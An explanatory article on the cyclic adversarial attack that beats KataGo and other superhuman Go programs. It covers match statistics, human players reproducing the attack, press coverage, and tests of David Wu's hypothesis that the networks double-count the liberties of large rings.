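The adversary also began to lose more often to checkpoint 39, the weakest of the four victims. The researchers doubt that this network evaluated the positions better. To set up such a large target, the adversary had to give away most of the board, and checkpoint 39 played many defensive moves when it was far ahead. The stones in atari gave it many easy captures, some of which happened to save the large group. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who often defend at random because they can't tell when a defence is needed. Checkpoint 39 still lost a fair number of games, which would be unlikely if it had recognised the trap.

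From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It did very well against checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, but struggled until nearly 500 million steps when KataGo searched. The researchers' explanation is that many of its rings took too few moves to capture, since successful attacks against KataGo with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three. This was often due to the kos and stones in atari from the adversary's previous method, presumably because they gave KataGo ways to save the ring at the last moment. Near the end of training, the adversary made rings that took more moves to capture and began to win consistently against victims with more search.

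This order of events fits the idea that search pushed the adversary towards longer traps, although the researchers did not test this separately. The turn to rings may not have been a chance result of this one training run. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* reports that the researchers later took an early checkpoint that did not yet attack rings and trained it against a version of KataGo retrained to resist the attack. This adversary also learned to make its victim form large rings.

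### Why some attacks fail

Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost to Latest with the defence and 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had lured KataGo into building a complete ring or one missing a single stone, and the attack failed only afterwards.

In four of the games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but let KataGo save it. In one of these games, a single move would have captured the ring and given the adversary a decisive lead, but the adversary played elsewhere.

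Some of these misses occurred because the adversary modeled KataGo as playing without search. It predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended for another turn, so it delayed, and the real KataGo then saved the group. In these cases the recursive search found the correct move, as it did in the positions from games against a victim with a million visits.

The adversary may also misjudge rings itself, since its network is a smaller version of KataGo's, or it may be too weak at Go to finish the attack reliably. The researchers mention both possibilities, but the ten games can't distinguish between them.

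In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture the ring. KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another of its groups. KataGo may have recognised the danger, but the researchers point out that most of these moves were also consistent with a player finishing a game with a large lead. It may therefore have escaped without detecting the threat, much as checkpoint 39 seems to have done.

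When the attack fails, the adversary loses heavily, because it has usually given up almost everything else. FAR AI lists 20 wins and four losses by the finished adversary in its sample games. Eighteen of the wins were by more than 100 points, and the losses were by 127.5, 155.5, 231.5 and 282.5 points. In the heaviest defeat, the adversary was left with about 36 of the board's 361 points.

### Why the attack needs a large board

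Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against Latest with 8,192 visits on every board size from its training. The adversary won games only on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, the only sizes on which it set up the cyclic structure. The researchers think the wins and the structure are related.

The most likely reason is a lack of room. The ring in the earlier example and its interior fill a six-by-six square, and another 24 points border it, for a total of 60. This would leave only 21 points for the rest of the game on a 9 by 9 board, but 84 on a 12 by 12 board. The attacker can save some space by using the edge of the board, because a ring has no liberties beyond the edge and White needs no stones there. But KataGo's ring still has to close, White needs stones strong enough to hold it in, and both players need space elsewhere during the long build-up.

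The adversary also had less practice on small boards. The five sizes below 12 by 12 made up only 11% of its training games. Yet 9 by 9 and 12 by 12 each accounted for 4% of the games, or about 40,000, and the adversary won only on the larger board. Lack of practice at a given size is therefore probably not the only reason it failed on 9 by 9, although what it learned on 13 by 13 probably carried over more easily to 12 by 12 than to 9 by 9. Neither the geometry nor the training data explains why the limit is exactly 12, and a different attacker might succeed on a slightly smaller board.

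## How often the attack wins, and against whom

### Match results against Latest

The cyclic adversary won every test game against Latest without search, and it still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The adversary itself used 600 visits. These are the main matches that Wang and colleagues ran:

| KataGo's visits | Pass-alive defence | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
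|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 41 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 36 | 72% | 58–84% |

The last column gives the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with each result, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method, which Wang and colleagues also use in their graphs. For example, the adversary won 36 of 50 games at ten million visits, which gives an interval from 57.5% to 83.8%. If its true win rate were 57.5%, it would win 36 or more games in only 2.5% of such matches, and if the rate were 83.8%, it would win 36 or fewer equally rarely. The interval is about 26 percentage points wide, and halving that width would take roughly four times as many games.

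Even so, 50 games are enough to show that the adversary wins more often than it loses. If the two players were evenly matched, the adversary would win 36 or more of the 50 games only about 0.13% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7%, probably from a different set of games, and that is well inside the interval.

The adversary clearly does worse against KataGo at a million visits than at 4,096. It is uncertain whether it does worse still at ten million. If the true win rates at one million and ten million were the same, a gap of five wins or more would occur by chance over a quarter of the time. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers also split the search into more parallel threads at ten million visits (1,024) than at a million (10). With the same number of visits, more threads tend to make KataGo weaker, so the ten-million-visit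 opponent was probably weaker than one would expect from its visit count.

Few people could use ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end home hardware. ELF OpenGo used only 80,000 per move when it won 20 games against professionals. At ten million visits, KataGo was examining almost 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary that beat it.

The adversary's win rate may fall for reasons other than KataGo detecting the trap more often when it searches more. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and those predictions get worse as the search grows. An earlier version that simulated the victim's search accurately won all its games in one series of tests. The finished adversary had also never trained against a victim using more than 131,072 visits. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues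 compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and therefore rarely eats a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous. The researchers therefore also studied single positions with different amounts of search.

The pass-alive defence seems to weaken KataGo slightly in ordinary play. Without search, the defended Latest won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one, and at 2,048 visits it won 461 of 1,000.

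The adversary also won all 50 games against a larger KataGo network from December 2022, which had 60 blocks and played with 200 visits, so Latest was not unusually vulnerable among the KataGo networks of its time. The larger network was the last of its size before the KataGo team added ring positions to the training.

### The adversary against people

One of the paper's authors, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 points as White. The same author beat the pass adversary by much larger margins with both colours.

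To get a larger sample, the researchers put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month under the name Adversary 0, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Kyu ranks go from about 30 for beginners down to 1 for good club players, and the amateur dan ranks go up from there. GNU Go, a free program from before the era of neural networks, plays at 10 to 11 kyu on the same server.

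The test put the adversary at some disadvantage, because its search used KataGo's network to predict people's moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary's tricks often fail even against other versions of KataGo. People on a public server can also play a bot repeatedly and learn how it plays, which may have lowered the adversary's rank. But neither effect seems nearly large enough to give a strong player a rank of 17 kyu.

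### The circle of wins

These results complete the loop the researchers were looking for. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs.

No single Elo rating can describe the adversary's strength, because it beats Latest but loses to a novice. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Latest's rating was estimated at 4,500 with 512 visits, and it is stronger with 4,096, so the adversary would need a rating above 5,100. That is well over 1,200 points higher than the best human's rating in 2022.

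The evidence comparing KataGo with professionals is the weakest, because Latest played no professionals in these experiments. Its rating comes from the chain of comparisons with other programs. Wang and colleagues check the low end of that estimate against games with people. Three bots on the KGS server played without search, using a KataGo network about 10 rating points weaker than Latest. They ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the server, below a human ranked sixth in Europe and above one ranked tenth. The researchers warn that people concentrate less online than in tournaments, that some cheat by using AI, and that anyone can study a bot's weaknesses. Still, the bots played at the level of strong European players, and the researchers estimate that adding search with 512 visits raises the rating by more than 1,700 points.

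Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 supports the same link for a later KataGo. Many experts had said beforehand that winning even one of three games with a two-stone handicap would be a success for Shin, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and some analysts thought even a six-stone handicap might not be too large. He won two games with ordinary Go. In the last one, according to International Business Times, he avoided complicated fights and built territory along the top and right of the board.

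### Transfer to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero is an open-source program that copies the training method of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. It used its final network, from February 2021, and up to 40,000 visits per move. ELF OpenGo used its final network and 80,000 visits. With these settings, both programs won most of their games against Latest at 128 visits, so both were probably superhuman. The researchers did not let either program resign.

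The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The 95% intervals are about 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, so the results do not show which program is more vulnerable.

Even win rates this low suggest that the attack works, because a novice should practically never beat these programs. The earlier estimate of ELF OpenGo's rating at 80,000 visits was 4395 or more. A player who wins 3.5% of games against it would be about 575 points weaker, which gives a rating of about 3820. That is close to the rating of the best human in 2022 and far above what a 17 kyu player should reach. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took the result against Leela Zero as a sign that the problem was peculiar to KataGo, but withdrew the objection after both one of the paper's authors and David Wu, KataGo's creator, replied.

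The adversary also played these games with a serious handicap, because its search still simulated KataGo and so kept planning for replies that its actual opponent didn't make. The researchers explained in the discussion that accurately simulating the other programs would have required a lot of extra software work, and they weren't sure it would help.

Wu tested the underlying weakness more directly by giving ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program of the same type, and examining the outputs of their policy and value heads. All three misjudged the positions badly, as KataGo did. He thinks the low win rates mostly reflect the adversary's lack of training against these opponents, although some programs may also prefer moves that make rings harder to set up. He expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would beat it consistently.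 Wang and colleagues did not train one, but the prediction fits well with what happened when people tried the attack.

### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, played the attack without computer help. His amateur rank of 6 dan is roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Even so, he would normally have no chance against KataGo.

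Pelrine's main test was against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS. It was the strongest bot there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93%, with a 95% interval from 68% to almost 100%). He also won when he gave the bot three, five and finally nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

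Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He could not use the adversary's search in any of these games, so he needed a plan that a person can remember and adapt to different positions. The published examples follow a similar timetable:

| Opponent | Groundwork for the ring | Ring surrounded | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
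| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

Pelrine won each game by resignation, despite playing imperfectly. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safe connecting move to surround the ring, and Leela Zero could later have escaped by capturing one of the surrounding groups. In the nine-stone game, the bot's extra stones surrounded his inside group from the start, and his own encirclement had many gaps. The bot could easily have made two eyes inside or captured important stones, but it did neither.

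Pelrine's win over Leela Zero is better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's 6.1% win rate. Pelrine could adjust to Leela Zero's actual moves, whereas the adversary kept predicting KataGo's. He also had no access to Leela Zero's network outputs and had not played it hundreds of thousands of times. An attacker could therefore learn the method from an open-source program and use it against a commercial one.

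Some readers questioned whether this was a human victory. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that a program had found the weakness, using a considerable fraction of the computing that went into KataGo. Its author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with the game. A player can't memorise every continuation, so the computer's discovery is useful only if the player can understand it and apply it in new positions. That seems right for Pelrine's games. But no human seems to have found the attack unaided, even though professionals and amateurs had played and studied KataGo for more than three years.

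### Other people and other programs

Wang and colleagues report that other people besides Pelrine have used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Sai is an open-source program based on Leela Zero, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. One of the researchers also pointed to videos on the Chinese site Bilibili, whose maker appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone head start.

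The paper doesn't report how many games were played or which search settings were used for these wins, and people are more likely to publish a win than a loss. The wins therefore show that the attack can work against these programs, but not how often. The only reliable win rates are still those from the researchers' own matches.

### Press coverage in 2023

The general press picked up the story in February 2023, when the Financial Times reported that Pelrine, "one level below the top amateur ranking", had comprehensively beaten a top Go program. Users of the forum Life in 19x19 were discussing the article by 18 February, in the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), where the first poster complained that it was unclear which program had lost. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reported that KataGo had lost 14 of 15 games. This is loosely correct because Pelrine's opponent, JBXKata005,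 is a version of KataGo, but it is not the standard program or the network called Latest.

Pelrine received no instructions from a computer during the games, although PC Gamer joked that humans can win if they closely obey a computer's orders. Mezha.Media reports that he told the Financial Times the attack was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Pelrine is a 6 dan player, so this probably understates the difficulty for most people.

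The paper lists ring positions among the known weaknesses of Go programs, but nobody knew that a player could produce them at will and win game after game with them. The Financial Times was therefore only partly right to call the flaw "previously unknown". The newspaper also wrote that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness. This can only refer to blind spots in general, and Pelrine's games are no evidence about chatbots.

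### Ke Jie's claim in 2026

In August 2026 the attack, or something very like it, made the news again in China. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles and lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now more or less beat the strongest Go programs because they had found a weakness. His remarks are summarised in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on a Chinese news portal. By his account, researchers had set a very weak program against a strong one, and people then found they could do the same. He said the trick is to play dumb. The human plays messy, apparently senseless moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses. He claimed that a human could win this way even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about the weakness then.

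Ke's post contains no game records, results or settings, and he does not name the program he beat, if he beat one. The weak program and the nine-stone handicap both match what Wang and colleagues published in 2023, so he may have been describing their work. He also leaves out the ring and the way to surround it, both of which Pelrine needed. Random and senseless moves alone won almost no games against the defended Latest when the researchers tested them with simple scripts.

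No one can check the claim about AlphaGo either, because DeepMind retired the program in 2017. But AlphaGo combined convolutional networks with tree search, as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo do, so it may well have had the same weakness. Ke, a strong professional, thinks the attack is real, but his remarks add no match results to those from 2022 and 2023.

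## How a network could miscount the liberties of a ring

A beginner can see that a surrounded ring is in danger, but KataGo's network evaluates it as safe. David Wu thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for nearly every group but counts the same liberties several times when a group forms a ring. Wang and colleagues report this in an appendix as his hypothesis, and Wu gave a fuller version in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

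### Passing counts from stone to stone

Each convolutional layer combines values only from adjacent points, so information about a distant stone arrives one step at a time. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Training also adjusts each layer separately, so a method one layer learns isn't automatically available to the next.

Wu argues that an easy way to count liberties under these conditions is to pass running totals along the stones of a group. In his example, a stone has an empty point to its north, stones of its own group to the east and west, and an enemy stone to the south. If a total of 3 arrives from the east, the stone adds its own liberty and passes 4 on to the west. If a total of 1 arrives from the west, it passes 2 on to the east. The whole group's total is the sum of the two incoming totals and the stone's own liberty, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

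Written as a formula, the total that a stone *s* passes to its neighbour *t* is

m(s→t) = ℓ(s) + the sum of m(u→s) over all other neighbours *u* of *s*

where ℓ(s) is the number of empty points next to *s*, and only stones of the same group count as neighbours. The sum leaves out *t* because *t* would otherwise get its own liberties back.

This rule works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. Only one path then connects any two stones, so each liberty is added to each stone's total once. The totals stop changing when the counts from the farthest tips have arrived. A ring has no tips, and two paths connect any two of its stones, so the counts keep going round and each lap adds the same liberties again.

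### A line and a ring of eight stones

The following algorithm is an illustration, and nobody has shown that KataGo uses it. A line of eight stones has four liberties, one each at the second, fourth, sixth and eighth stones. In every round, each stone passes to each neighbour its own liberties plus whatever arrived from the other side in the round before. Joining the ends of the line makes a closed ring with the same liberties. The table shows the estimated total at a stone that has a liberty (in the line, the fourth stone).

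| Rounds | Estimate in the line | Estimate in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 16 | 4 | 17 |

The correct count is 4 in both cases. The estimate for the line reaches 4 after four rounds and stays there. The estimate for the ring is 5 after four rounds, because the liberty on the opposite side has arrived from both directions. After eight rounds, the stone's own liberty has also come back to it twice, and the estimate continues to grow by eight with every further lap.

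On a real board, a ring of eight stones encloses a single point, and KataGo has no trouble with rings that small. The 20-stone ring described earlier, along the sides of a six-by-six square, is more realistic. It has 36 liberties, and each stone touches two empty points. The adding rule gives 42 after 10 rounds and 82 after 20. Part of the error comes from the four empty points in the inner corners, which touch two stones each and so count twice even in a single pass. Wu's version of the rule subtracts something for shared points like these, but the totals still travel around the ring, so the same liberties are counted again on each lap.

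According to Wu's paper on KataGo's design, an ordinary block contains two convolutional layers. Latest has 40 blocks, so if it follows the same design, totals could travel about 80 steps, or four times round a 20-stone ring. The network need not use all its layers this way, but always stopping early would not solve the problem, because totals need 39 rounds to travel between the ends of a 40-stone line, while a ring of 20 is already overcounted after ten.

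A wrong count matters most in a race to capture. Suppose the ring has five liberties left and the stones surrounding it have seven. The ring is lost even if KataGo moves first. But if the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, the race looks like ten against seven, and KataGo seems to have time to play elsewhere.

### Why training would settle for this rule

Wu contrasts two ways to define a group's liberties. The rules of Go count the distinct empty points next to the group. The alternative is a recursive sum, in which each stone adds its own liberties to those of its neighbours without turning back. The first definition is mathematically more elegant, but the second is easier to compute because it needs no record of the stones already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when their code explores a network of points without marking the ones it has visited,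 so that it works on trees but fails on loops.

To count a ring correctly, the network would have to pass on information about where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring a total had already covered. It could give every point on the board its own channel, but that would take 361 channels, and Latest has 256 for everything it computes. Cutting the ring at one stone and counting it like a line would take fewer channels, but every part of the ring would have to use the same cut, and establishing that would take several more layers. A correct rule is almost certainly harder to learn than the adding rule, which is all Wu's argument requires.

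Small rings don't pose the same problem. The stones around a one-point eye form a ring, and four stones in a square form a loop, so a network that failed on every loop would play terribly. Wu says that a few layers are enough to recognise such shapes, that they are extremely common in training, and that the network needs to recognise them anyway to count eyes. The first layer of the network described in Wu's paper covers a five-by-five area centred on each point, so from any stone in the ring around a one-point eye, it covers the whole ring.

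Large rings are probably harder because they can take so many shapes that the network can't learn them one by one, whereas the ring around a one-point eye looks nearly the same every time. Distance alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because each layer after the first extends the network's view by one point in every direction. Information can therefore cross the six-by-six ring after four layers and the entire board after 17.

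Large rings are also rare. Wu estimates that a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason occurs in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news in the Go world. The forum user luigi, in *Ars Technica article about go*, quotes an earlier post in which Wu says that many of the rings that do occur are alive anyway. In those cases the network can miscount the liberties by using the adding rule and still judge correctly that the ring is alive, so training has no error to correct.

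Rings are rare as a proportion of training games, but even 0.1% of Latest's training games would be about 57,000. Training, however, reduces the average error over all positions, and a change that helps slightly in every game can reduce that average more than one that helps a lot in one game out of a thousand. When it does, training does little to direct the network's limited capacity toward rings.

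Self-play may reinforce the mistake because both players use the same network. If one wrongly evaluates its ring as safe, the other probably does too and doesn't attack. The ring then survives, and the result of the game supports the wrong evaluation. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that cyclic attacks also beat a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of convolutions, and names self-play as a likely remaining cause. Wu's account does not depend on convolutions alone, since rarity could lead another kind of network to a similar shortcut.

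KataGo's self-play includes some deliberate variety. Wu's paper describes games that begin with random moves drawn from the policy head, about 14 on average on a full-sized board. In 5% of games, KataGo also picks an early move from a handful chosen at random, and in 2.5% of positions it tries an alternative move. These measures produce strange openings and isolated mistakes, but they would rarely produce a large, vulnerable ring, which usually takes dozens of moves by both sides. In the typical game described earlier, the encirclement alone took more than a hundred moves.

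### What KataGo's input features already supply

KataGo's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to work out those counts itself. Ordinary program code computes these marks, so they are correct for rings too. According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs sometimes fail to detect that a very large group can be captured on the next move, and the liberty inputs reduce this problem in KataGo.

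So the network always has the information that a ring is down to its last two liberties. It can still miscount four or more, and a ring's fate often depends on its liberties long before only two are left. In Pelrine's even game against JBXKata005, the bot's ring still had several liberties at move 189 but could no longer avoid capture, which came nearly 40 moves later.

The inputs also describe only the current position, so before a move that connects two groups, the network has to predict how many liberties the combined group will have. The half-trained adversary exploited this against victims without search, which connected two groups and lost both. With search, KataGo can examine the position after the connection and get correct inputs for it.

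Global pooling doesn't supply the missing counts either. If one black group has 5 liberties and another has 30, the average over the board is the same as for two groups with 17 and 18. The maximum can show that a large count exists somewhere, but not which group it belongs to. Pooling could count a ring correctly if the network first isolated the liberties of that group, because each point would then enter the average once. But the network would have to do this separately for every group, and in the networks Wu's paper describes, only two or three blocks use pooling.

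A missing liberty count can't fully explain the shortest traps. Six of the sampled games at 1,600 visits had only three moves to capture, two of them the adversary's. A player can normally remove only one liberty per move, so the ring must have had about two liberties at the start of this sequence. KataGo still went wrong, although its input would have marked them. Another input marks stones that the opponent can capture through repeated atari, and it probably marked the ring too.

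The network may miscount eyes. In the post that luigi quotes, Wu describes a rule that walks along the group "counting eyes and/or liberties". A group with two eyes is safe even if those eyes are its only liberties, so an input showing two liberties doesn't necessarily mean the group is in danger. If the network counts one eye twice while going around the ring, it could evaluate the ring as permanently safe. An inflated liberty count would be weaker evidence of safety, because even a group with many liberties dies if it has no eyes and can't escape or capture the stones around it.

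The input also marks pass-alive areas, which would normally include a ring with two real one-point eyes but not a ring whose second eye the network has detected by mistake. But many groups that are alive in practice are unmarked until late in the game, so the network can't treat every unmarked group as in danger.

### A wrong number, a wrong verdict and a wrong forecast

KataGo may miscount the liberties of a ring, wrongly judge the ring to be alive, or overestimate its own chance of winning. Each error can occur without the others, but descriptions of the attack often treat them as one.

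KataGo's wrong forecast is the best-established error, because the value head outputs the forecast directly. But a wrong forecast doesn't by itself indicate that the network miscounted liberties. KataGo also predicted an almost certain win in the pass attack, which involved no miscounted group.

The evidence that KataGo evaluates the ring as alive is strong but indirect. KataGo leaves the ring undefended when one move would save it, even though the ring is usually large enough to decide the game. If KataGo leads by 60 points with the ring alive, losing a ring of 50 stones would leave it about 40 points behind, so a forecast of near-certain victory makes sense only if the network predicts that the ring will survive. KataGo's prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game shows a group's expected fate more directly than its win estimate, which reduces the whole board to a single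 figure.

The wrong liberty number is the most speculative of the three, because none of the network's outputs is a liberty count. A network could judge the ring alive because it counts too many liberties, counts an eye twice, or has learned that large groups in an area it dominates nearly always live. It may not store an exact count. Strong players care more about how many moves a capture would take, including preparatory moves, than about the literal number of liberties, and a network trained to win would probably learn something similar.

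### Cases that don't quite fit

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that liberty counting can't be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems involving groups with inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if KataGo handles inside liberties well in ordinary groups but fails when there is a large ring, the ring is the likely cause. That seems right, but it doesn't show what the network does wrong when there is a ring.

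A bigger difficulty is that KataGo also misjudges some rings that are one stone short of closing. Strictly speaking, such a group is a line, so the adding rule should count it correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably still treats it as a ring. This is plausible because good players treat stones with a small gap between them as connected if the opponent can't cut them apart, and a convolutional layer can pass information across the gap as easily as along the stones. If so, the groups over which the network adds up liberties differ slightly from groups as the rules define them.

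Double counting also doesn't explain why the half-trained adversary could capture large groups that mostly weren't rings. Those attacks rarely worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so they may have exploited a different, shallower weakness.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that a convolutional network tends towards a local counting rule and trains on too few rings to correct it, but he offered the specific recursive sum "without explicit evidence or confirmation". In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that people are "not entirely sure why" networks make this mistake.

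In the interview he emphasises a different shortcut, which concerns false eyes. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a shape called the *two-headed dragon*, in which two chains of stones form a loop and meet at two eyes that both look false. The group is alive because each chain touches both eyes, so the opponent can't capture either chain by playing in one eye while the other is empty.

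A network that followed the false-eye rule of thumb would call a living loop dead. The cyclic attack depends on the opposite mistake, judging a doomed ring to be alive, so the rule can't explain the attack on its own. Double counting liberties would make a ring look safer than it is. If the network does this, breaking the ring at one point should correct the evaluation even if the liberties stay the same, and Wu reports that this happens in many of the positions the adversary produced.

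## Tests of the liberty-counting explanation

Wang and colleagues and David Wu both tested the double-counting explanation by editing positions to break a ring while changing as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues also compared the values inside the network before and after such edits, hoping to find where the error arises.

### How one stone can break a ring

The ring of 20 black stones described earlier runs along the sides of a square with corners at D4, J4, J9 and D9. If White has three stones just outside the corner at J9, on J10, K10 and K9, and one just inside it, on H8, the ring has 33 liberties, and the black stone on J9 touches none of them.

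If the stone at J9 is changed from black to white, the other 19 black stones are still connected the long way round and have the same 33 liberties. White's stones inside still can't get out, because H8 and J9 touch only diagonally. But the black group is now a line with two ends. Go players call the pattern at the corner, where two black and two white stones cross diagonally, a *crosscut*.

Both positions have 33 liberties, but the adding rule from the previous section overcounts them. In the line, a black stone next to two empty points has an estimate of 36 after 20 rounds, because three inner corner points count twice, and the estimate stays there. In the ring, the full 36 arrives from both directions, and adding the stone's own two liberties gives 74. A network that counted this way would probably rate the ring as much safer than the line, and the difference should appear in its estimate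 of who is winning.

### Four pairs of positions

Wang and colleagues prepared four pairs of positions. They changed as little as possible within each pair, keeping the best move, the player in the lead and the status of every group the same. They then had KataGo's networks evaluate the positions without search.

| Pair | Edit | Ring | Fate of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed position | Two adjacent stones switch colour | Closed, then broken | Dead in both |
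| Human game | One stone switches colour | Closed, then broken | Dead in both |
| Living ring | One stone moves by one point | Closed, then open | Alive in both |
| Control | The most recent move changes | Already broken in both | Unchanged |

The researchers built the constructed position by hand and kept it simple, with few moves available. Switching the two stones changes neither the score nor any group's liberties. The human-game pair comes from a game between KataGo and one of the researchers. The edit in this pair changes the score by at most one point, which doesn't affect who wins, and leaves the liberty counts unchanged.

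KataGo's position is lost in both of these pairs, whether or not the ring is closed, so its evaluation should hardly change. Yet many KataGo networks evaluate the closed and broken versions very differently. Presumably they rate the closed ring as safe and the broken one as lost, which is the pattern Wu found in his own tests. The appendix text gives no win rates for these positions, so it doesn't show how large the change was or whether it was similar in every network.

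The living-ring pair comes from a game between the adversary and KataGo in which KataGo had just closed its ring. The researchers replaced that move with a nearby connecting move, which let them shift the stone that opens or closes the ring. The pair tests whether the network responds to a closed ring even when the ring is safe. It can't show an error disappearing, because KataGo was in fact winning.

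The control pair comes from the same game. It tests whether a small edit near a large group produces the same response when no ring opens or closes.

### Do liberties inside the ring confuse the network?

Besides having an unusual shape, a ring surrounds an enemy group and has some of its liberties inside, where the two groups may share them. Either feature could confuse the network even if it doesn't count any liberties twice.

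*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which raised inside liberties as an objection to Wu's theory, also says KataGo very likely misjudges groups that encircle living groups, but it doesn't develop a competing theory. Such a theory would attribute the error to the surrounded enemy group, or to liberties shared with it, rather than to the closed loop that accompanies them.

In a reply in the discussion, Wu describes a test that separates these possibilities. He took many positions in which the adversary had caused a misjudgement and edited them to break the ring while keeping the inside group surrounded, for instance with a crosscut. These edits removed the misjudgement. He illustrated this with three positions, A, B and C, which all contain a surrounded group. The surrounding group links back to itself only in A. Positions like A consistently caused trouble, while those like B and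 C were "completely fine".

Wu also varied where the liberties were. KataGo misjudged closed rings and judged broken rings correctly, whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the inside group. This is strong evidence against the inside-liberty explanation. If shared liberties caused the error, it should have shrunk when most of the liberties were moved outside, and it should have persisted when the ring was broken but the shared liberties remained.

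The edits also make two simpler explanations unlikely. KataGo might have learned that very large groups usually live, or that its stones are safe wherever it dominates the board. But a group of 19 stones is about as large as one of 20, and changing one stone hardly affects who dominates the area.

The evidence that the ring itself causes the error is therefore strong. Wu and Wang's team both changed the ring while holding other features fixed, and reached the same conclusion. The main weakness is in the reporting. Wu doesn't say how many positions he tried or give the network's estimates, and Wang's team chose only two pairs in which the ring was dead. Positions selected because they showed the effect would give a cleaner result than a random sample. Even if the pairs were selected that way, it is hard to see why a network that ignored the ring would change its evaluation so much over one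 or two stones.

KataGo also misjudges some rings that are one stone short of closing, which seems to conflict with Wu's finding that it correctly judges groups that don't link back. Whether the missing point is occupied may explain the difference. In a crosscut, a white stone occupies that point, so Black can't close the ring there. If the point is empty, Black may still be able to fill it, so the network may treat the ring as closed. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly, because the only one of their pairs with such a gap is the one with the living ring.

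### The same error in four programs

Wu's hand tests, in which Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudged ring positions as KataGo did, also provide evidence about the cause. They are easier to interpret than an adversary's win rate because the tester puts the ring on the board, so the victim's style of play has no influence. A win rate also depends on that style. In a comment on Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Wu suggests that programs trained to maximise their score may be easier to exploit because they ignore more of the opponent's moves.

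The results also make KataGo's liberty inputs an unlikely cause. As Du explains, Leela Zero receives only the stone positions from the last eight time steps and whose turn it is. It has no input that marks liberties. If KataGo misjudged rings because of its partial liberty counts, Leela Zero should not have the same problem.

There is weaker evidence that two Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, also misjudge ring positions. A member of the paper's team pointed to a video in which both programs, along with KataGo, misjudge a series of them, but the team had not confirmed this at the time.

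KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all make the same error, but they are not four independent tests of double counting. All four use convolutional networks and learned through self-play, so they could share any shortcut that this design encourages. Their agreement shows that the error was not an accident of one training run, but a calculation other than double counting could still produce it.

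### Nine versions of the network

To find the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues recorded the *activations* of its main layers, from the input to the end. Activations are the values that a layer computes for a given position.

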